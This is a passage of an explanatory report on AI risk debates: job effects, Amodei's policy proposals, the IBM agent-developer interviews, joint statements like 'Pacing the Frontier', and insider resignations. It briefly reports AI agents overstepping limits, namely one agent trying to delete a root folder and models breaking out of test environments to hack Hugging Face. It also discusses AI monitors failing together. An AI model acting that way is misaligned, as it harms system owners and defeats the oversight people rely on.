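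Young workers seem to be worst affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Employment of experienced workers held steady. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

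Both findings can be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead isn't on a payroll as a programmer, but isn't unemployed either.

Findings on unemployment also conflict, and this conflict is harder to resolve. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, because people in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs. The different measures of exposure may explain the difference, since Kaymak uses what AI can do and McCrory uses what people do with Claude.

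These figures are evidence against the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, since unemployment stayed far below 10% in the first year. They provide little evidence about 2030. They are also consistent with what he wrote in January, that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. If interest rates fall and hiring recovers everywhere except in the exposed occupations, the case that AI is holding back hiring there will be much stronger.

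### Paying people who lose their jobs

Amodei's remedies begin with better data and incentives for employers to keep staff. In June, he also proposed wage insurance, under which a worker who moves from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one would receive the $20,000 difference. Wage insurance helps only while there are other jobs to take. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would turn to a universal basic income, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising taxes on capital gains.

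In 2025 he suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models, which Axios thought could raise trillions of dollars. In his January essay, he imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion a year, so it would take about eleven years to raise $1 trillion. Paying ten million unemployed people $50,000 a year each would cost $500 billion a year.

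### Who could use AI to kill, and who would

Amodei worries more about biological weapons than about any other way individuals or small groups could use AI to cause destruction. Making one takes years of training and great discipline. People with both usually have careers to lose and little wish to kill strangers, while most people who want to kill on a large scale lack the skill, which AI could supply.

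As a made-up example, suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million would release a plague if able to, and one in ten thousand has the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI gave the ability to one person in ten, the expected number would be 30.

Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He takes especially seriously the objection that few attackers may want to use a biological weapon, because the work would take months, the attacker might become infected, and a disease can't easily be aimed at particular people. But he thinks this reluctance is "very flimsy protection", because over several years only one person has to try.

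Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, the filter makes up nearly 5% of running costs, so a competitor without one could charge less. Amodei therefore wants legislation. He also wants companies that sell made-to-order DNA to be required to screen their orders. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

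In January he still thought most regulation should begin with disclosure. By June he wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a release only on those grounds. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had persuaded him that the risks had arrived, although in January he had paid less attention to cyberattacks than to biology, partly because cyberattacks are less likely to kill people.

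### Fear of governments and companies

Amodei thinks people should probably worry "substantially more" about concentrated power than about misuse by individuals, although it is not one of the four dangers. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. Armed drones controlled by AI might carry out those orders, and an AI that could read everyone's messages could list a government's opponents before they organised.

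He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He would refuse to sell China advanced chips and would help democracies arm themselves, but he would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

His June essay adds more specific limits. Courts or a legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons, and police would not be allowed to use them. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's.

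These proposals would give democratic governments powerful weapons and a veto over new models, even though Amodei ranks those governments second among the actors he fears. He acknowledges the tension and wants the veto to include protections against political favouritism. The checks he proposes for AI companies are weaker. He relies on safety regulation and internal bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up.

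### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

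The letter argued that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This is the race argument with a proposed solution. If each company would refuse as long as the other did, telling each where the other stood could be enough to make both refuse. But the employees who signed weren't the ones negotiating. A thousand employees is about half a per cent of the two companies' combined workforce, though probably a much larger share of those who build the models.

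The letter didn't stop the deals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, and that Google had done the same by early May. Altman, who had said he supported Anthropic's limits, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Under Google's agreement, its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

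Permission to use AI for "any lawful purpose" allows more than it seems to, because American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers. An AI system could combine that data into a detailed picture of someone's life. In his June essay, Amodei asks Congress to close this loophole.

Alex Turner, the safety specialist who told McLean that AI might take over on a person's orders, was by then at Google DeepMind. He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful". He sees military contracts and AI takeover as closely related worries. Another Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and that the real danger was the precedent for more capable systems. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls asking senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to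 act against such a deal, and writes that nearly all declined.

### What 35 product developers worried about

Engineers who turn models into products rarely talk about risk in these terms. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, who were building AI agents for tasks such as customer support. Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In an interview of about an hour, they then ranked five of those risks and diagrammed one, showing its causes, its consequences and what the team had done about each.

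The developers noticed risks that could stop the product from working or keep customers from accepting it. Nineteen discussed inaccurate output, 16 discussed actions nobody could explain or trace, and 14 were concerned about agents leaking personal information or company secrets. Eight worried about agents breaking their own rules. One team's security staff had caught an agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wrecked the computer it was running on.

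The developers acted when a risk threatened the business. Their most common reasons for giving a risk priority were the quality of the agent's work (14 developers) and users' willingness to adopt it (13), while 11 mentioned regulation. Poorly understood problems also got higher priority. However, 22 said that safeguards made engineering more expensive, and 15 described risks that were at least partly someone else's responsibility. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and didn't really see regulatory concerns as part of the job.

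The measures available to the developers mostly limited what the agent could do on its own. Fifteen had restricted its freedom to adapt, for instance by replacing its own plans with a fixed sequence of steps. Others required a person to approve risky actions or gave the agent fewer tools. These measures help, but they remove some of the abilities customers are paying for.

Frontier researchers have different words for several of the same problems.

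| Situation | IBM developers | Frontier researchers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does what its rules forbid | Policy violation | Misalignment |
| Nobody knows why it acted | Poor traceability | Lack of interpretability |
| One AI checks another's work | Validator agent | Scalable oversight |
| Agents replace office workers | Not a central concern | Job displacement |

The paired terms have similar but not identical meanings. A developer can trace an action by recording which documents and tools the agent used, whereas interpretability researchers want to know what the network was computing. Calling a failure a "policy violation" suggests that tighter permissions will fix it, while calling it "misalignment" suggests that the same tendency will show up elsewhere.

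But both groups face the same difficulty when they use AI to check AI. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because language models ran them. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and an independent checker catches 90% of those mistakes, 1% of tasks still go wrong. If the checker is a similar model with the same blind spots, the figure could stay close to 10%. Amodei likewise warns against relying on good AI systems to restrain bad ones, because developers train them all in similar ways and they may fail together.

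The IBM sample probably overstates how much ordinary developers think about risk, because Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on risk. They also all came from one company. Each interview was about a product, so a developer who didn't mention job losses may still have been worried about them.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI companies are already doing. In March 2023 they and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted regulators to focus on how workers are exploited, how people's data is taken, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Amodei also lists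 concentrated power as a risk, but he fears what a future AI could do for those in power, whereas the four critics objected to the power AI companies already had.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue more mildly that equating AI safety with preventing extinction puts off researchers who work on other dangers, misleads the public about the field, and gives people who doubt the extinction argument a reason to resist all safety measures. Of the 383 papers they reviewed, the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an everyday cause of errors. This shows that safety research is broader than its reputation. But their search largely left out preprints and online forums, where researchers publish much of the work on existential risk.

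Defenders of the warnings reply that concern about one danger needn't reduce concern about another, and that some measures address both. Outside testing, for example, can identify both discriminatory and deceptive models.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but it doesn't cover legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money and might well neglect one danger to address another.

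The IBM interviews suggest that developers neglected present harms for a different reason, which is that they were busy getting a product to work. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI. The developers didn't treat either as central, though many worried about leaking data. Extinction can't have distracted them, because it isn't among the ten risks the study identified.

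## What developers agree to when they sign joint statements

Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei both signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, the day it appeared. Within two months, Coxon resigned from Amodei's company because he thought it was gambling with everyone's lives. People who disagree that much can sign the same statement if it leaves out what they disagree about, so their signatures mean little unless the reader knows what the text commits them to.

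The more claims a joint statement makes, the fewer people will sign it. Suppose 90% of researchers accept each claim, their opinions on different claims are unrelated, and they sign only if they accept every claim. Then 90% would sign a text with one claim, 59% a text with five, and 35% a text with ten. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, gave a similar reason for keeping it short. He said that in a longer text, "people might object to small details" (quoted by Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

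### Four statements compared

The table covers the four best-known statements. It leaves out the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees asked for protection if they criticise their companies.

| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Developers who signed | Developers who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI labs, and governments if the labs didn't act quickly | Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, three DeepMind researchers | The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
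| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and many senior researchers | Musk, and anyone at Meta |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Nobody by name | Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | The heads of those companies |
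| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | Over a thousand employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Altman and Hassabis, on the first day |

The pause letter was the only one of the four statements that asked companies to act immediately. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) quoted OpenAI's view that developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "We agree. That point is now." Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which has no technical content but doesn't mention a pause. Meyer suspects that the lack of detail attracted Altman and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, because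 the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. That explains why signing was easy, though they may also have believed the statement.

Chief executives don't sign a statement just because it is short. The request in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is thirty words long, only eight more than the sentence on extinction, but it would prohibit what Altman's company says it is trying to build. Altman could sign the extinction statement and continue training models.

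The prohibition also has more signatures in total than the pause letter, even though it demands more. The institute's website lists 134,015 for the prohibition and 31,810 for the pause letter. Anyone could sign either, and most signers will never have to stop building anything. Stronger demands reduce signatures mainly among people who would have to change what they do.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. By July 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier". He didn't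 have to change his mind to sign it, because he had objected to a demand without a mechanism, and the new statement asks for someone to build one.

Organisers who want both a strong text and prominent names could keep the text strong and persuade people who privately agree with it to say so in public, as a commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* suggests. This is slower, and it only works on people who already agree.

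### Signing without agreeing

Many people sign joint statements they partly disagree with. In the spring of 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of them. They report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter mentions. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

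People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted companies, regulators or the public to pay attention. Some also sympathised with developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethics professor, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached didn't take part, and many of those who did were academics rather than developers. But the organisers give a similar account. Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter with advice from a few experts, and the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent," the institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before publication.

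A signature on a long statement is hard to interpret because readers can't tell which parts the signatory accepts. Vardi's signature on the pause letter shows only that he thought the letter worth publishing. Someone who signs a single sentence about extinction very probably accepts it. Weak statements commit their signatories to less but can be better evidence of what they believe.

### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

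Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the 2026 statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

The statement opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future, though nothing guarantees it. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need a way to gain time for dealing with "emerging risks", putting security measures in place and improving oversight. Competition pressures every company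 and country not to slow down alone, and the world has no technical or governance tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor new models.

Someone who agrees with all of this statement believes that automated AI research carries a real risk and that tools for pacing it are worth having. They needn't believe that anyone should slow down now, or that AI could kill everyone. The statement doesn't specify what the tools are, who would control them or what would justify using them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think the companies want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Someone who opposes that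 system could still sign the statement honestly.

### Who signed it

The first-day list has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names from the public. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. Notebookcheck lists Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among the signatories. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence among the developers, Elon Musk's company.

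Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that first evening.

| Company | Signatures found | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some employees have none. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, so anyone whose job title also includes the name could be counted twice. The Google figure is less reliable still, because its signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in the cloud business, while the staff figure is far too small to cover the whole company. The share for all of Google is closer to 0.1 per cent.

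Even an accurate figure for the share of all staff who signed could be misleading about researchers' views. If a company had 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, and 400 of the 500 people who signed were researchers, then 10% of the staff signed but 40% of the researchers did. A missing signature also doesn't show disagreement, because an employee may not have seen the statement or may have thought it too weak.

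Signing was also riskier at some companies than at others. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and the company endorsed the statement, linking it to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI endorsed it too, saying that progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of those two companies risked little by agreeing with their bosses. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg complained on the same day that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). A Meta employee's signature is therefore better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's.

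Meta's 62 signatures are also a change from May 2023, when Time called its employees "notably absent" from the extinction statement. New staff account for some of the change. Dawn Song, for example, signed in 2023 as a Berkeley professor and in 2026 as a Meta vice-president.

Company endorsements deserve more caution. OpenAI also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July in which 235 companies defended models that anyone can download and modify. A company could support both statements if it wanted to release current models openly and slow the development of later ones. But developers can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so open release makes it harder to pace development, and OpenAI didn't have to choose between the two to sign either text.

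### Seventy comments

Seventy signatories left public comments, which show more of what they meant. The next table sorts the comments in three ways, counting each comment once in each. A comment that mentions several dangers counts under the gravest, and mentioning only "risk", "safety" or speed doesn't count as naming a particular danger. A comment that gives several reasons for coordination counts under the one listed first in the table. For the last question, a comment counts as "yes" only if its author wants AI development to slow down or thinks more time is or will be needed.

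| Question | Answer | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | People lose control of AI, or humanity doesn't survive | 21 |
| | Another catastrophe or an attack | 4 |
| | Other harm to society, such as lost jobs, concentrated power or change that is too fast | 15 |
| | Nothing in particular | 30 |
| Why coordinate? | Competition or commercial pressure | 22 |
| | The tools must be ready before anyone needs them | 7 |
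| | Companies shouldn't decide alone | 6 |
| | None of these reasons | 35 |
| Does AI development need to slow down? | Yes | 13 |
| | Perhaps, so people need a way to do it | 18 |
| | The comment doesn't say | 39 |

Some comments are hard to classify, and another reader would classify a few of them differently. Even then, the number of people who clearly wanted a slowdown would be well below half.

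Leo Gao of OpenAI was one of the 13. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," he wrote, comparing an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who signed the same text, did not believe that the current pace "is yet dangerous" but thought it could become so within a couple of years. Song called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, but said nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a sudden one.

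Grace Atwood of Anthropic went further, writing that slowing down "does not mean decrease pace of research and development". She wanted the industry to shift more of its effort to safety. A headline that a thousand developers want to slow AI down would misrepresent her position.

The signatories also disagreed about whom to trust. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one, because he opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

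Commenters most often gave competition as the reason for coordinating, but they had just read a statement that gave the same reason, so some may have been repeating it. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, gave a more unusual reason: he thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. Schulman and the organisers of the extinction statement call this common knowledge, meaning that each person knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too. A developer who privately wants a slowdown may say nothing for fear of being the only one, and a long list of colleagues' names removes that fear.

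About 6% of first-day signatories commented, and they weren't representative of the rest. Meta's staff wrote 14 comments, nearly one for every four signatures, while Anthropic's wrote 22, or one for every 24. People with reservations have more reason to explain themselves, so doubts may be more common in the comments than among signatories overall. Most commenters also gave their names where their employers could see them, which may have made some more cautious. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that society was unprepared for AI, "and that terrifies me", but Max Kaufmann, also of Anthropic, wrote under his own name that he was "quite scared" of the pace.

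### The dispute over the wording

Only five of the 70 comments refer to humanity's survival, and none uses the word "extinction". Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the statement is as evasive as the comments. He went through it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz answered him.

Soares objected most to the tone. He read the hopeful opening as a polite way of saying that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it, and wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI has the potential to kill everyone. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the softest part of the text and regretted it. He thought Soares was too harsh about "potential" but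 would have preferred "potential upside".

The most important disagreement between Soares and Mowshowitz is about the phrase "emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would take it to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, as OpenAI's had just done to Hugging Face, while the signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice because people who fear different things can all support preparing to slow down without first settling which fear is correct.

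The comments suggest that Soares was right that the phrase was ambiguous but wrong about who understood it in which way. Some signatories did mean the graver danger, but others were thinking of cyberattacks, jobs or institutions that can't keep up, and many mentioned no particular danger. The phrase hid differences among the signatories as well as between them and the public. This limits the common knowledge that Klingner hoped for, because an engineer who sees a thousand colleagues' names learns that they want the tools, but not how many of them fear for their lives.

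Soares also doubted that security measures or oversight would hold back a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz answered that they are necessary even if they aren't enough, and that the text doesn't claim they are enough. Soares considered the reference to existing work on monitoring models an attempt to pretend that things were under control. Mowshowitz defended the reference, which he thought was meant to make the request easier for the White House to accept.

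Soares proposed rewording the middle of the statement to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that version and thought people ought to be able to sign it, since "may" already allows for doubt. But he believed that far fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop". Gao and Hadfield could both accept "pace" because it covers stopping, slowing a little and several options in between.

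Mowshowitz is probably right that a stronger text would have lost people such as Sawyer and Song, but nobody knows how many. The organisers could find out by asking the signatories whether they would also sign Soares's sentence. If nine in ten said yes, the softer wording gained little and made the danger sound smaller than most signatories think it is. If only Gao and a few hundred others said yes, the statement needed its ambiguity to get more than a thousand names.

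## How insiders dissent and resign

Most of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took little risk, because their companies endorsed it. Opposing an employer is riskier. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought loyalty, the attachment that makes people put off leaving, could be useful because it keeps critics inside long enough to have some effect. But managers have little reason to listen to people who will never leave, so voice depends partly on a credible threat of exit.

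Dissenting and resigning have different consequences for employees at an AI company. Much of their pay comes as shares that vest, meaning that they own the shares only after working there for a set time, so employees who resign sooner lose the unvested shares.

| Cost | Leaving | Criticising the company from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Loses any shares that have not vested | Keeps earning shares, but criticism may lower their value |
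| Colleagues | Loses daily contact with people who share the work | Still sees them every day, including those who feel betrayed |
| Access | Stops seeing unreleased models at once | Keeps access unless the company restricts it |
| Legal exposure | Confidentiality agreements still apply | The same agreements apply, and the company can also dismiss the critic |

An employee who stays silent out of loyalty avoids all of these drawbacks but has to live with helping to build something they think is dangerous.

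### From Hinton to Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He was 75 and already famous, so he gave up much less by leaving than a young engineer would.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars. When the terms became public, OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's vested shares and would not enforce the ban. But the threat could keep people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious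 risks’ of AI*.

Jan Leike resigned that same month, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Fortune (2024) read this as suggesting that he had not left over safety, though people still often count his departure as a protest. His farewell is weak evidence of why he left, since OpenAI's terms at the time gave anyone leaving a financial reason to be polite.

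On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics through their vested shares.
- It should give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
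- It should let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory then working at a frontier developer.

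Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. The hotline meets only part of the second principle, because it doesn't connect staff with a regulator or anyone else outside the company. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators later pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

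Some people keep criticizing their former employer after they leave. In 2025, Hilton and other former OpenAI employees filed a court brief accusing the company of abandoning its non-profit roots, according to Fortune. They could no longer lose their jobs for speaking out, though they had also lost their inside access.

Anthropic had few public resignations until Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and closed with a poem by William Stafford. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and says people online mocked it.

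### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had spent about three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have begun to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still held shares in OpenAI.

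He announced his departure in seven posts on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He thought that preventing disaster might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat program).

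Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". He named nobody, so outsiders can't compare anyone's public and private statements. Such a gap can also have innocent causes, since a chief executive's words can move markets and people sometimes exaggerate among friends. But if he is right, the executives he heard play down the danger in public, contrary to the suspicion that executives overstate it to sell their products.

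His colleagues supported him unusually quickly. Evan Hubinger backed him in the post that put the risk of extinction above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could, but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" have one, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. This admission is more useful than his percentage, because he can only guess at the chance of extinction but would be among the first to know if Anthropic had such a plan.

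He presumably meant that Anthropic had no plan it could expect to work, since Samuel Marks described a plan of sorts, in which AI systems align their successors. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, also said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The blogger paddo (2026) adds in *I Agree With Jacob* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and that Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that Amodei agreed only about the danger, and wanted to slow progress rather than halt it.

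### Why this warning spread

Leike's post drew about 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can view a post several times, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

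Coxon's warning was not new, and Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Lichtenberg considers several other explanations, beginning with a public that was ready to listen. In February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, American opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, but 77% were worried about electricity prices, which have nothing to do with extinction. Dislike of AI companies may have made people keen to share bad news about them, whether or not they feared superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face in July probably mattered more for the warning itself, because it gave Coxon's readers an example of AI agents out of control that Sharma's readers didn't have.

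A second explanation is that serving staff confirmed what Coxon said. According to paddo, this turned one man's claim into a disclosure, whereas the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. The timing makes it hard to know how much of the audience these replies brought. Axios reports that all three Anthropic researchers posted on the same night, while The Next Web dates Hubinger's reply to the following day. Either way, the posts were already spreading very fast. The replies probably did more to persuade journalists and politicians to take Coxon seriously than to bring him his first readers.

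Lichtenberg's third explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it to others. A related process, the information cascade, can mislead even careful people. Suppose ten people each have a little evidence of their own about whether a claim is true. The first two find that theirs supports it and say so. The third person's evidence points the other way, but two opinions seem to outweigh one, so the third agrees. The other seven reason the same way, and all ten end up endorsing the claim based on two people's evidence.

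The replies from Coxon's colleagues look more like what Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, calls a preference cascade, in which people voice an opinion they already held privately once others have made it safer to speak. Hubinger and Marks had each already concluded through his own work that AI might be dangerous, though they had also worked in the same company and read many of the same arguments. Members of the public who became worried that week had much less to base their worry on besides the posts and one another. The number of worried people is therefore weak evidence of whether the warning is true, and Lichtenberg makes the same point about the number of views.

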